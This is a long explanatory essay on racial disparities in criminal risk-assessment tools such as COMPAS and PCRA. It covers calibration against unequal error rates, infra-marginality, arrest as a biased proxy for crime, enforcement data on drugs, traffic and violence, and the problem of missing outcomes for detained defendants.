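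## Differences in recorded reoffending rates

In Broward County, a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants were arrested again within two years. Several researchers think this difference explains most of the gap in risk scores. A tool that predicts rearrest accurately will tend to give higher scores to the group with the higher rearrest rate, even if race is not an input. This explanation relies on arrest records, which may not accurately reflect the crimes people committed.

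*A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed about 5,000 of ProPublica's cases and found that 81% of defendants with the highest COMPAS score had a new arrest, compared with 22% of those with the lowest. COMPAS was again close to calibrated by race. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants had a new arrest.

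| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 52% | 39% |
| Share rated medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 22% |

These base rates are probably too high because of the data error that Barenstein later found, but his correction leaves a gap of 13 percentage points between the groups.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that the second and third rows of the table follow from the first. A group's base rate is a weighted average of the rearrest rates in its low band and its medium-or-high band. If each band has the same rearrest rate for both races, a group can have a higher base rate only if a larger share of its members is in the medium-or-high band. That group then also has a higher false positive rate, for the reason Chouldechova described.

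COMPAS can produce this pattern without using race because its inputs differ by race. Black defendants are more likely to have prior arrests, for example, and prior arrests predict new ones.

### One threshold and two groups

The same pattern appears even if a court knows each defendant's exact chance of rearrest. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets the threshold by weighing costs, as Long does. Under this rule, a court should detain someone if their chance of committing a crime is greater than the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50%. The threshold is the same for every group as long as the costs and benefits are the same for everyone.

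Suppose a court applies this 50% threshold to two groups of 1,000 people, treating rearrest as the crime it wants to prevent.

| Exact chance of rearrest | Group A, people | Group A, new arrests | Group B, people | Group B, new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 400 |

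The court flags everyone in the 60% and 80% rows, which is half of group A and 30% of group B. Of the people it flags, 160 in group A and 100 in group B would not be rearrested if released. Counting the people it does not flag as well, 500 in group A and 600 in group B would not be rearrested, so the false positive rate is 32% for group A and 17% for group B. The false negative rates are 32% and 50%. These gaps resemble the ones ProPublica found, but here every estimate is correct and the court treats people with the same risk alike.

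A court holds group A to a stricter standard if it detains people from group A at a level of risk at which it would release people from group B. Testing for this requires looking at people near the threshold, but group error rates also count people far from it. Suppose police arrested another 500 people from group A, each with a 10% chance of rearrest. The court would release them all, and 450 of them would not be rearrested. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 32% to 17%, the same as group B's. The disparity in false positive rates would disappear, but no one would be better off and 500 more people would have been arrested.

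Economists call this problem infra-marginality because the statistics depend on people away from the margin, which here is the threshold. It also affects Northpointe's preferred measure. In the example, 68% of the flagged people in group A are rearrested, compared with 67% in group B, because more of those in group A are in the 80% row. Someone who saw only these figures might think the court had demanded slightly stronger evidence against group A. Part of the four-point gap among flagged defendants in Broward County may have the same cause, since white defendants' scores clustered at the low end.

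An outcome test looks for discrimination by comparing how often decisions about each group turn out to be right, such as how often loans are repaid. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a test that estimates decision thresholds and the distributions of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simpler outcome test could give misleading results.

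These findings do not show that COMPAS gave each person the right score. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women in Broward County who scored 7 were rearrested, compared with more than 60% of the men with the same score. Women with a 7 had about the same risk as men with a 5. A court that detained everyone with a 6 or higher would therefore hold some women while releasing men who were just as risky.

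A score can be calibrated by race and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated, but the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Equal rearrest rates at each COMPAS score are therefore limited evidence of fairness. A stronger test is whether the formula leaves out facts that would separate low-risk from high-risk defendants.

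### The federal courts' tool

The federal study that Larson and colleagues cited supports the same explanation with data on many more people. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) examines the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what services to offer them. The PCRA has a maximum score of 18, and its 15 items cover criminal history, employment and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes.

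Researchers started with 48,475 Black and white offenders assessed between 2010 and 2013. Because the Black offenders were younger on average and more often male, the researchers matched each Black offender with a white offender of similar age, sex and type of offence. This left 33,074 people, whom they followed for at least a year. During that time, 31% of the Black offenders and 24% of the white offenders were arrested again.

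A series of logistic regressions tested the PCRA for predictive bias. The first model predicted arrest from the PCRA score alone, the second added race, and the third also let the effect of each extra point differ by race. If adding race improves the prediction, the same score corresponds to different arrest rates for Black and white offenders. For arrests of any kind, neither addition improved the prediction significantly. For violent arrests, adding race improved it slightly, because white offenders had somewhat fewer arrests than Black offenders with the same score.

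| PCRA risk category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

After matching, the average PCRA score was 7.4 for Black offenders and 6.2 for white offenders. Criminal history accounted for 66% of this difference, and employment and education for another 28%. Before matching, the gap was 1.9 points, and criminal history accounted for 73% of it. But the PCRA's criminal history section gives up to two points for being young, so part of that 73% reflects a difference in age.

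In Skeem and Lowenkamp's data, criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did, and it accounted for 76% of the statistical link between race and a later violent arrest. They regard it as a mediator, a step on a possible path from race to arrest. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has called it a proxy for race, but they disagree because, by their definition, it would be a proxy only if it predicted arrest solely because of its link with race. These findings support the view that the scores follow recorded differences, but do not explain why Black offenders had longer records.

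The study was not fully independent, because Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which developed the PCRA. It also provides little information about detention. Federal courts do not use the PCRA at sentencing, and Lowenkamp advises against using it that way without further research.

### Ordinary people given the same facts

If the gap comes from the records, people who make predictions from the same records should produce it too. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested this with 1,000 of the Broward County defendants, paying online workers to predict who would be arrested again within two years. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) describes the design. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their age, sex, charge and criminal record. After each prediction, the worker learned whether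 it was right. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and the majority answer became the group's prediction. A second set of workers also saw each defendant's race.

Groups of web survey workers predicted rearrest correctly 67% of the time when they weren't told the defendants' race and 66.5% of the time when they were. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time on the same defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Workers who didn't know the defendants' race still overestimated rearrest for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants, according to O'Malley's notes on a talk by Dressel. COMPAS erred in the same way. Telling the workers the defendants' race left the racial gaps about the same.

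Dressel says in Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018) that Black defendants are more likely to have prior crimes on their record, so anyone who relies on the record will flag more of them. Dressel and Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy with a model that used only age and the number of prior convictions.

The experiment is good evidence that the racial gap does not depend on something hidden in the COMPAS formula, since the workers never saw the formula. But the workers were not judges, and the feedback gave them a chance to learn from the same arrest data that researchers use to test COMPAS.

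A crowd also may not be able to replace a formula. Bansak treated the share of workers who predicted a new arrest as an estimate of its probability and found that these estimates were often too extreme. Two statistical models using the same seven facts gave more reliable probabilities. When Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, participants were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical model, but algorithms did better than people under other conditions.

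### Predictions from an unequal past

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that any prediction based on an unequal past will carry that inequality into the future. All prediction works by finding patterns in past events and assuming they will continue. If an event occurred more often in one group, an accurate method will predict it more often for that group. Judges also base their estimates on past cases, but they rely on memory and impressions, which are harder for others to examine than a formula.

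Mayson therefore doubts that courts can solve the problem by removing inputs linked to race, adjusting the scores or going back to judges' own estimates. Mayson expects human prediction to be at least as unequal as the tools. Dressel and Farid's results fit that expectation, but their participants were online workers, so the results are not conclusive about judges.

Calibration supports Mayson's main point. A calibrated tool's average predicted risk for a group equals that group's base rate, so in the federal sample it would have to be 31% for Black offenders and 24% for white offenders. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest reducing the gap in scores by giving less weight to criminal history. That could narrow the gap in points, but if the gap in average predicted risk falls below seven percentage points, the scores can't be calibrated for both groups.

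Even an accurate forecast does not show that a court should detain anyone. In the federal study, 21% of people in the highest risk category were later arrested for violence. In a commentary from Marquette University Law School, this rate is questioned as grounds for a longer prison term because it is far below the certainty courts require for a conviction. Under Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule, detaining someone with a 21% risk is worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing a violent crime is almost five times the harm of detention. Some people would accept that ratio, but the forecast does not show whether they should.

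Mayson also argues that risk can justify steps to prevent harm but cannot by itself justify punishment. Blame is a judgement about choices a person has made, while risk is an estimate of what may happen. Someone can be high-risk because of poverty or a bad neighbourhood without being more blameworthy.

Supporters of detention can reply, as Huq does, that it also protects people in the defendants' own communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single threshold can therefore serve each community's interests as well as the public's. Their argument depends on counting all of detention's harms, and detention may itself cause crime. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer 2019), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, found evidence in Philadelphia court records that incarceration raised the chance of later convictions, even after controlling for other risk factors. If so, part of the risk that a tool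 measures today comes from past incarceration.

### Changing what a high score leads to

If the scores accurately predict rearrest and the base rates differ, the most direct remedy is to change what happens to people with high scores. The racial gap in average penalties that Chouldechova calculated shrinks if a high score leads to a lighter penalty. With the 20-point gap in false positive rates in the 2016 analysis, the average penalties would differ by six days if a high score added 30 days in jail, and by about five hours if it added one day.

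Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest replacing bail requirements with alternatives such as electronic monitoring, so that no one goes to jail unnecessarily. The evidence on monitoring is mixed. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) cites a Florida study that compared similar defendants and found fewer new crimes among those on monitors, with the smallest reduction among violent offenders. Mayson thinks the evidence that monitoring deters crime is weak and notes that the devices are a substantial burden on the people who wear them.

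Mayson would usually respond to risk with support and reserve detention for people who pose an acute threat. Support could mean help with housing, work, treatment or getting back a driving licence. Courts could also hear cases sooner, which would leave less time for a new arrest or a missed court date. If a high score brought useful help, a higher false positive rate for Black defendants would be much less concerning.

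Mayson's main example is Supervision to Aid Reentry, a federal programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison. It accepts only those whom the PCRA rates as having a medium or high risk of violent crime. Judges meet participants regularly and ask what help they need, and a team helps them find jobs, housing, counselling and legal advice. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their release revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not take part. The programme did not assign people at random, so its participants may already have been more motivated. Mayson discloses having volunteered there as a law clerk.

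New York City's supervised release programme offers social services and court reminders to defendants who would otherwise stay in jail before trial. Between July and September 2018, 85% to 92% of participants in each borough appeared in court, and at least 90% avoided a new felony arrest. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show that the support caused the results. But they suggest that the city could release many of the people it had been detaining, and that most of them would appear in court and avoid a felony arrest.

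Support can also become a form of control, because federal judges can send people back to prison for breaking the conditions of their release, including treatment conditions. A programme that puts more conditions on high-risk people therefore gives them more ways to be sent back. Mayson points to another danger in focused deterrence, a policing strategy that offers social services to people at high risk of violence while threatening them with harsher punishment. The services have often not been provided. A court should therefore make help voluntary where it can, and fund it before using scores to decide who gets it.

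Barabas and colleagues want to use data to find out what causes reoffending. The weights in a risk-assessment tool cannot show this, because an input can predict rearrest without causing it. They cite an example from the researchers Seth Prins and Adam Reich, in which heavy policing may lead to both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment would then predict rearrest, but a therapy programme that reduced resentment would not reduce arrests if the policing stayed the same.

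Barabas and colleagues recommend using prediction models to suggest possible causes, then testing programmes in randomised trials. They cite a trial in Philadelphia in which, by their account, light supervision reduced new crimes more than intensive supervision did. But the people in that trial were low-risk, so it does not show what would help people with high scores. A survey they cite found that only 16% of criminal justice interventions had been evaluated in randomised trials.

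When a support programme has more eligible people than places, a court could choose participants by lottery. Everyone eligible would have the same chance of a place, and the court could compare new arrests among those who got one and those who did not to learn whether the programme reduced them.

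## Predicting arrest in place of crime

Courts mainly want to prevent crime, but nearly all the studies described so far measure success by new arrests, as would a lottery for support programmes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from another, a tool can predict arrest accurately and still be wrong about who is more likely to commit a crime.

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps between a crime and an arrest. Police first have to learn of the crime, either from a report or by discovering it themselves, as with drug possession and drunk driving. Once they have a suspect, they may arrest, fine or warn that person. Any of these steps can work differently for different groups, and police sometimes arrest the wrong person. A tool trained on convictions also reflects the decisions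 of prosecutors and courts. One trained on missed court dates avoids most of these problems but doesn't predict crime.

### Two groups that offend equally

Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups commit one crime within two years. Police arrest the offender in 50% of group A's cases and 70% of group B's, and never arrest anyone innocent. The rearrest rate is then 15% for group A (0.3 × 0.5) and 21% for group B (0.3 × 0.7). A model calibrated to arrest makes group B look 1.4 times as risky, although the two groups offend at the same rate.

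A threshold can turn this into a much larger difference in treatment. Suppose half of each group has a 10% chance of committing a crime and the other half has a 50% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crime, lower-risk half | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a crime, higher-risk half | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of an arrest, lower-risk half | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of an arrest, higher-risk half | 25% | 35% |

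A court that flags everyone with at least a 30% chance of arrest will flag half of group B and nobody in group A, even though each person it flags has a counterpart in group A who is just as likely to commit a crime.

An auditor who checked the model against arrest records would find it well calibrated, because people with a predicted 35% chance of rearrest are rearrested 35% of the time. The auditor would see unequal error rates but could attribute them to the groups' different base rates of rearrest, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did for Broward County.

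More arrest data would not help, because a rearrest rate combines how often people offend with how often police catch them. Rates of 15% and 21% would also result if 25% of group A and 35% of group B offended and police caught 60% of offenders in both groups. The model would then be right about the groups' relative risk. The arrest records would be the same in both cases, so determining which is true requires evidence from outside those records.

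The example assumes one crime per offender. If each offender committed five crimes and each group's chance of arrest per crime stayed the same, 97% of group A's offenders and 99.8% of group B's would have at least one arrest. Unequal policing therefore distorts the label most for people who offend rarely and for crimes that seldom lead to arrest.

### Drug and traffic offences

Drug use is one of those crimes. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared police records of marijuana possession, use and buying from 2017 to 2019 with a national survey of how often people use the drug. For each of 2,083 counties, it divided the number of recorded incidents by the estimated number of days of use, separately for Black and white residents. In 1,494 counties, a day of marijuana use was more than twice as likely to lead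 to a police record if the user was Black. Some of these estimates rest on few incidents, but the rate for Black users was less than 0.8 times the rate for white users in only 38 counties.

The gap shrinks if the comparison uses days on which people bought marijuana in public. By that measure, the ratio is above two in 574 counties and below 0.8 in 372. Young Black men in the survey bought marijuana more often than young white men and were more likely to buy from strangers and in public places. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* gives similar national figures. Black people made up 13% of the past year's cannabis users and had 23% of the drug arrests those users reported, but they also made 24% of the purchases. They had about twice as many arrests per user as everyone else, but about the same number per purchase.

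These figures weaken the case that police discriminate, but they do not make arrest a better label. Even if officers treat everyone they see the same way, people who buy drugs on the street will have more arrests than people who buy them in a friend's home. A tool trained on those arrests would exaggerate the difference in how often the two groups use drugs. The exaggeration would matter less if a court considered street purchases more dangerous, but the court should then say so openly.

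The survey depends on people admitting to drug use, which both groups seem to under-report. Black respondents may under-report it more, but Butcher and colleagues think the difference is too small to explain the disparity. They found similar gaps for alcohol offences. The enforcement rate for Black residents was more than double the white rate in 73% of counties for driving under the influence and in 62% for drunkenness.

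*Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) used location data from about 25 million car trips in ten US cities to measure speeding without relying on drivers' own reports. The share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h over the limit was almost unrelated to the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. But after adjusting for driving behaviour, the researchers found about 20% more speeding stops in areas where 75% of residents were non-white than in areas where 75% were white.

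Cities differ widely from that average. By the same comparison, their estimates imply nearly three times as many stops in the non-white areas of Mesa, Arizona, but about 45% fewer in those of Houston. One reason is that police concentrate on a few places. In each city, more than half of the speeding stops were in areas with only 10% of the residents, so where police park their patrol cars can create a racial disparity in either direction.

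Cai and colleagues had no data on the race of the drivers in their sample, so they could compare only neighbourhoods. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compares individuals, using the phone locations of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cautions that this may not hold for other drivers or other states.

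A stop for speeding can lead to an arrest if the officer finds drugs or an outstanding warrant. Nobody knows how often this happens. Butcher and colleagues note that the police data do not record what led to the search in a marijuana case.

### Violent crime

For violent crime, researchers can compare arrests with victims' accounts. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) does this using the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which people in a sample of households report crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. It reports that Black people made up 13% of the US population but 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes. According to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), in earlier comparisons of this kind the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matched the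 mix that victims described.

This is good evidence that unequal policing does not explain most of the racial gap in arrests for violence. However, it depends on victims identifying an offender's race correctly, and it covers only the national average. Black offenders could be more likely than white offenders to be arrested in some cities and less likely in others, and the national totals would still match.

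Fogliato and colleagues therefore looked at individual crimes. They used records that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept the cases with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. This left about 3.5 million incidents, three-quarters of them simple assaults, the least serious type of assault. They calculated how often each type of crime led to an arrest.

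| Crime reported to police | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were arrested at a higher rate than Black offenders for every type of crime examined, the opposite of the pattern for marijuana. If these rates held for all violent crime, a tool trained on violent arrests would understate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

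Much of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders far more than the rate for white offenders.

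Fogliato and colleagues also adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. After this adjustment, the odds of arrest for robbery were about 27% higher for white offenders, the differences for assault were tiny, and those for rape and murder were not statistically significant. The results also changed with the sample. In simple assaults on Black victims, for example, white offenders seemed less likely to face arrest. The researchers warn against treating any one of these numbers as the effect of race.

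Researchers have suggested two reasons for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police records contain almost nothing about cooperation, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out crimes that nobody reported. According to the National Crime Victimization Survey, only two in five violent crimes were reported to the police in 2019.

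The direction of the error therefore depends on the offence. A tool that predicts any new arrest combines drug arrests, which probably overstate Black defendants' relative risk, with arrests for violent offences, which may understate it. The overall effect depends on the mix of offences and can differ between cities.

### Whether anyone can measure true offending

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) says it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to estimate the risk of true offending directly. This would mean that no reliable figures on offending by race exist, which seems correct for crime as a whole but is too strong for particular offences. Phones record drivers' speed whether or not an officer is watching, and most victims of a robbery know that it happened. Data from phones and victims can show whether police are more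 likely to act against one group for the same offence.

They cannot show how often the people a court is scoring will offend. That would require following the same people for years and recording both their crimes and arrests. Some studies do this through interviews, but Fogliato and colleagues note that these studies have mostly followed young people in a few places, so the results may not apply to adults elsewhere.

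Zilka and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a simulation. They took 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated their scores on four tools, including the PSA's scale for new arrests. They then used the drug and victim surveys to estimate how many crimes each demographic group had committed without an arrest. They assigned those crimes to people at random, giving more to people with more arrests for the same offence.

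Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records had nearly the same scores. On the PSA's scale from 1 to 6, the average gap was about 0.06 points. When the researchers matched people on their estimated crimes instead, the gap rose to about 0.36 points, with Black people scoring higher. Across the four tools, the gap was 0.5% to 2.8% of the score range when people were matched on arrests, and 4.5% to 10.7% when they were matched on estimated crimes.

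The exact sizes are uncertain because the extra crimes are simulated and the arrest rates are national averages, not figures for Harris County. The gap persisted when the researchers changed their assumptions about how to distribute the crimes. The gap partly reflects the tools' inputs, since past arrests and convictions raise the scores. But the result shows how comparing people with the same arrest record can hide a gap between people with the same history of crime.

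### How much hidden crime would change the verdict

Another approach is to ask how biased the label would have to be to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use a parameter, α, for the share of white defendants who reoffend without being arrested. To keep the main analysis simple, they assume that police make no false arrests and catch every Black reoffender. In practice, α can stand for the additional hidden offending among white defendants. It is the difference between their true reoffending rate and their recorded rearrest rate:

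α = P(reoffends | white) − P(rearrested | white)

Nobody knows which white defendants reoffended without being arrested, so the method covers every possibility, from all of them having the highest scores to all of them having the lowest.

In ProPublica's original data, the two groups' rearrest rates differ by 12 percentage points. If α were 0.12, both groups would have the same reoffending rate, and 294 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest would be hidden reoffenders. The table shows how this would change the error rates for white defendants. The third row covers the case where COMPAS flags hidden reoffenders at the same rate as those with a new arrest.

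| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% |
| White, hidden reoffenders flagged at the usual rate | 16% | 48% |
| White, no hidden reoffenders flagged | 29% | 60% |
| White, all hidden reoffenders flagged | 5% | 37% |

In every case, the white false positive rate stays below 45% and the white false negative rate stays above 28%. Fogliato and colleagues found that under most arrangements the disparities would be larger than recorded. Equal reoffending rates would remove the mathematical conflict between the fairness measures, but COMPAS would still have unequal error rates at this threshold.

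Calibration is more fragile. COMPAS could fail a standard statistical test of calibration by race if α were 0.04, and would fail it whatever the hidden reoffenders' scores if α were 0.07. Given white defendants' recorded rate of 39%, these values mean that white reoffenders would be about 9% and 15% less likely than Black reoffenders to have a new arrest. Butcher and colleagues found differences many times larger for marijuana. COMPAS would fail a more detailed test with as few as 20 hidden reoffenders if they all had a score of 8. But failing such a test means only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the difference may still be too small to matter to a defendant.

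In Pennsylvania, the same kind of bias could explain why the state sentencing commission's tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have that tool, so they built one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and found the same pattern among 55,031 offenders. Their tool could be calibrated for reoffending if α were as low as 0.03. On the more detailed test, it would be calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. If that many did, lowering white offenders' scores to match their arrests would make the tool less accurate at predicting crime and widen the racial gap in scores.

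The method doesn't estimate α, and these examples assume that white defendants committed most of the hidden crimes. That assumption fits the drug data but not the data on reported violence. If Black defendants committed more of the hidden crimes, COMPAS would understate their risk, and the Pennsylvania tool would be even less well calibrated than it looks. The results show that equal rearrest rates at each score are weak evidence of equal reoffending rates, but they aren't evidence that either tool is biased in a particular direction.

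### When more information makes a prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding an input can make a model worse when the label is biased. Developers often assume that extra inputs can only help, because the fitting procedure gives no weight to useless ones.

Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but police make an arrest for 20% of crimes in the first person's neighbourhood and 40% in the second's. The first has probably committed about ten crimes and the second about five. If the average for people like them is six crimes, and both move halfway towards that average in the next period, the first will commit 8 crimes and the second 5.5. But the first can expect 1.6 arrests (8 × 0.2) and the second 2.2 (5.5 × 0.4).

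Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a neighbourhood where crimes more often lead to arrest. That person will commit fewer crimes than the other but is more likely to be arrested. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the neighbourhood improves the model's prediction of arrests, but it then gives the higher score to the person who will commit fewer crimes.

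More generally, leaving out a new input reduces the average squared error in predicting crime if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the new input is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. The proof also requires the prediction to change linearly with the new input. If arrests differ from crime only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, more information is still better.

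To test this on criminal cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. They trained one model on age and the number of past arrests, and another that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Both models predicted real rearrests. The researchers had no data on reoffending, so they simulated it with the equation:

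log(p / (1 − p)) = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Here p is the chance of a new crime, and Z is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The number ρ sets how the district is related to crime among people with the same age and arrest record. The smaller model was better at ranking people by their chance of reoffending when ρ was negative, and the larger model was better when ρ was clearly positive.

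The experiment cannot show which model a county should use, because nobody knows the real value of ρ. It could be positive if a heavily policed district also has conditions that lead people to commit more crime. Many tools already leave out neighbourhood, so the result may have little immediate benefit. But it does mean that a developer who wants to add an input should explain why it would predict crime, not just show that it predicts arrest.

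### Other labels and the errors they bring

The most common fix is to predict only violent arrests, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. This removes the distortion from drug enforcement, but arrest rates also vary between violent crimes. Among the crimes in a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, about 29% of reported rapes and 63% of reported aggravated assaults led to an arrest in the average state. Someone with a 30% chance of committing a rape that is reported would therefore have about a 9% chance of being arrested for it, compared with 19% for someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault that is reported. A judge who relied on a score that predicts arrest could be too lenient with the first person.

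Location causes a similar problem. A person who commits a simple assault is twice as likely to be arrested in Nashville as in Memphis, so a tool trained on simple-assault arrests across Tennessee could understate the risk in Memphis. Most cities have too little data to solve this by building their own tools. Arrests for violent crimes are also rare, which makes them harder to predict, as the COMPAS violence score showed.

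Convictions are a better label than arrests if the main worry is false arrests, since a court has examined the evidence, but they still omit crimes that police never discover. In the earlier example, if 60% of arrests led to a conviction in both groups, the recorded rates would fall from 15% and 21% to 9% and 12.6%, and group B would still look 1.4 times as risky as group A. Zilka and colleagues expect the step from arrest to conviction to add racial disparities of its own. Some guilty people also avoid conviction because a witness doesn't testify, and a slow case may end after the period the tool covers.

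An advantage of predicting missed court dates is that courts observe them directly. A separate score for them, like the PSA's, lets a judge respond to a high risk of missing court with a reminder instead of detention. But someone who forgets a hearing or cannot get time off work gets the same label as someone who flees. A court that wants to detain people only for flight needs a label that distinguishes between them.

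Developers can also change how much different arrests count. Zilka and colleagues suggest giving less weight to arrests for offences where the chance of being caught probably varies most between groups, such as drug possession. This would reduce the distortion caused by those differences, but the tool would be worse at predicting those offences. It could also become worse at predicting more serious crimes if drug arrests help to predict them.

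At bail, it is probably best to use one score for missed court dates and another for serious violence, with drug possession left out of both labels. These outcomes are closer than "any new arrest" to the reasons a court might detain someone. Each county should still check how often its police make arrests for the crimes in the label, by race and neighbourhood, and report how large a difference in the chance of arrest would overturn the tool's calibration. For COMPAS, a 15% difference would be enough. A county that cannot rule out one that large should not describe its scores as equally accurate predictions of crime.

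## Biased records and missing outcomes in the training data

Even with a better label, past policing and bail decisions could still distort the scores. Critics often use "biased training data" to describe three separate problems. Inputs such as prior convictions partly reflect how closely police watched a person. Outcomes are missing for defendants who stayed in jail, because they had no chance to miss court or be arrested while free. Every decision by police or judges also adds to the records that developers will use to build the next model. These problems can push scores in opposite directions, so we can't tell which group the bias favours just from knowing that the data are biased.

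### Gaps in the inputs

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace racial gaps in scores to individual inputs. They define a defendant's misconduct potential as whether the person, if released, would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended. By their definition, an algorithm discriminates if Black and white defendants with the same potential get different scores on average. This measure combines balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class into a single number.

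If a score is a weighted sum of inputs, the score gap is a weighted sum too:

score gap = (input gap 1 × weight 1) + (input gap 2 × weight 2) + …

An input gap is the difference between the average values of an input for Black and white defendants who have the same misconduct potential.

Suppose a tool starts everyone's score at 0.15, adds 0.20 for a prior felony conviction, and subtracts 0.10 for being over 40. The table uses invented numbers to compare Black and white defendants with the same potential.

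| Input | Black defendants | White defendants | Input gap | Weight | Effect on score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior felony conviction | 35% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.20 | +2.0 points |
| Over 40 | 30% | 25% | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.5 points |
| Total | | | | | +1.5 points |

Black defendants' scores are 1.5 percentage points higher on average, although the two groups have the same potential and the tool does not use race. The conviction record causes the gap, and age offsets a quarter of it. An input that differs greatly between the groups does little harm if its weight is close to zero.

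Arnold and colleagues applied the formula to 12 inputs common in pretrial tools, covering age, sex, the current charge and the defendant's record. In New York City, all 12 differed by race among defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Researchers need to know every defendant's misconduct potential to calculate an input gap, but they can observe it only for defendants who were released. This is called the selective labels problem. In the New York data, 31% of Black defendants and 24% of white defendants stayed in jail before trial because the judge refused bail or they did not pay it.

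The defendants with missing outcomes are not a random sample. A judge may notice something at the hearing that never enters the records, such as a relative offering the defendant a place to stay. Among defendants with identical records, those whom judges release are therefore probably safer than those they detain. A model trained only on released defendants will tend to underestimate the risk of detained defendants.

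In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem while consulting for a small-loans company. When the model and a loan officer disagreed, the company could check whether the borrower repaid only if the officer had granted the loan. At bail, the outcome is missing when the tool would release someone the judge detained, and a county that wants to jail fewer people needs to know about exactly those cases.

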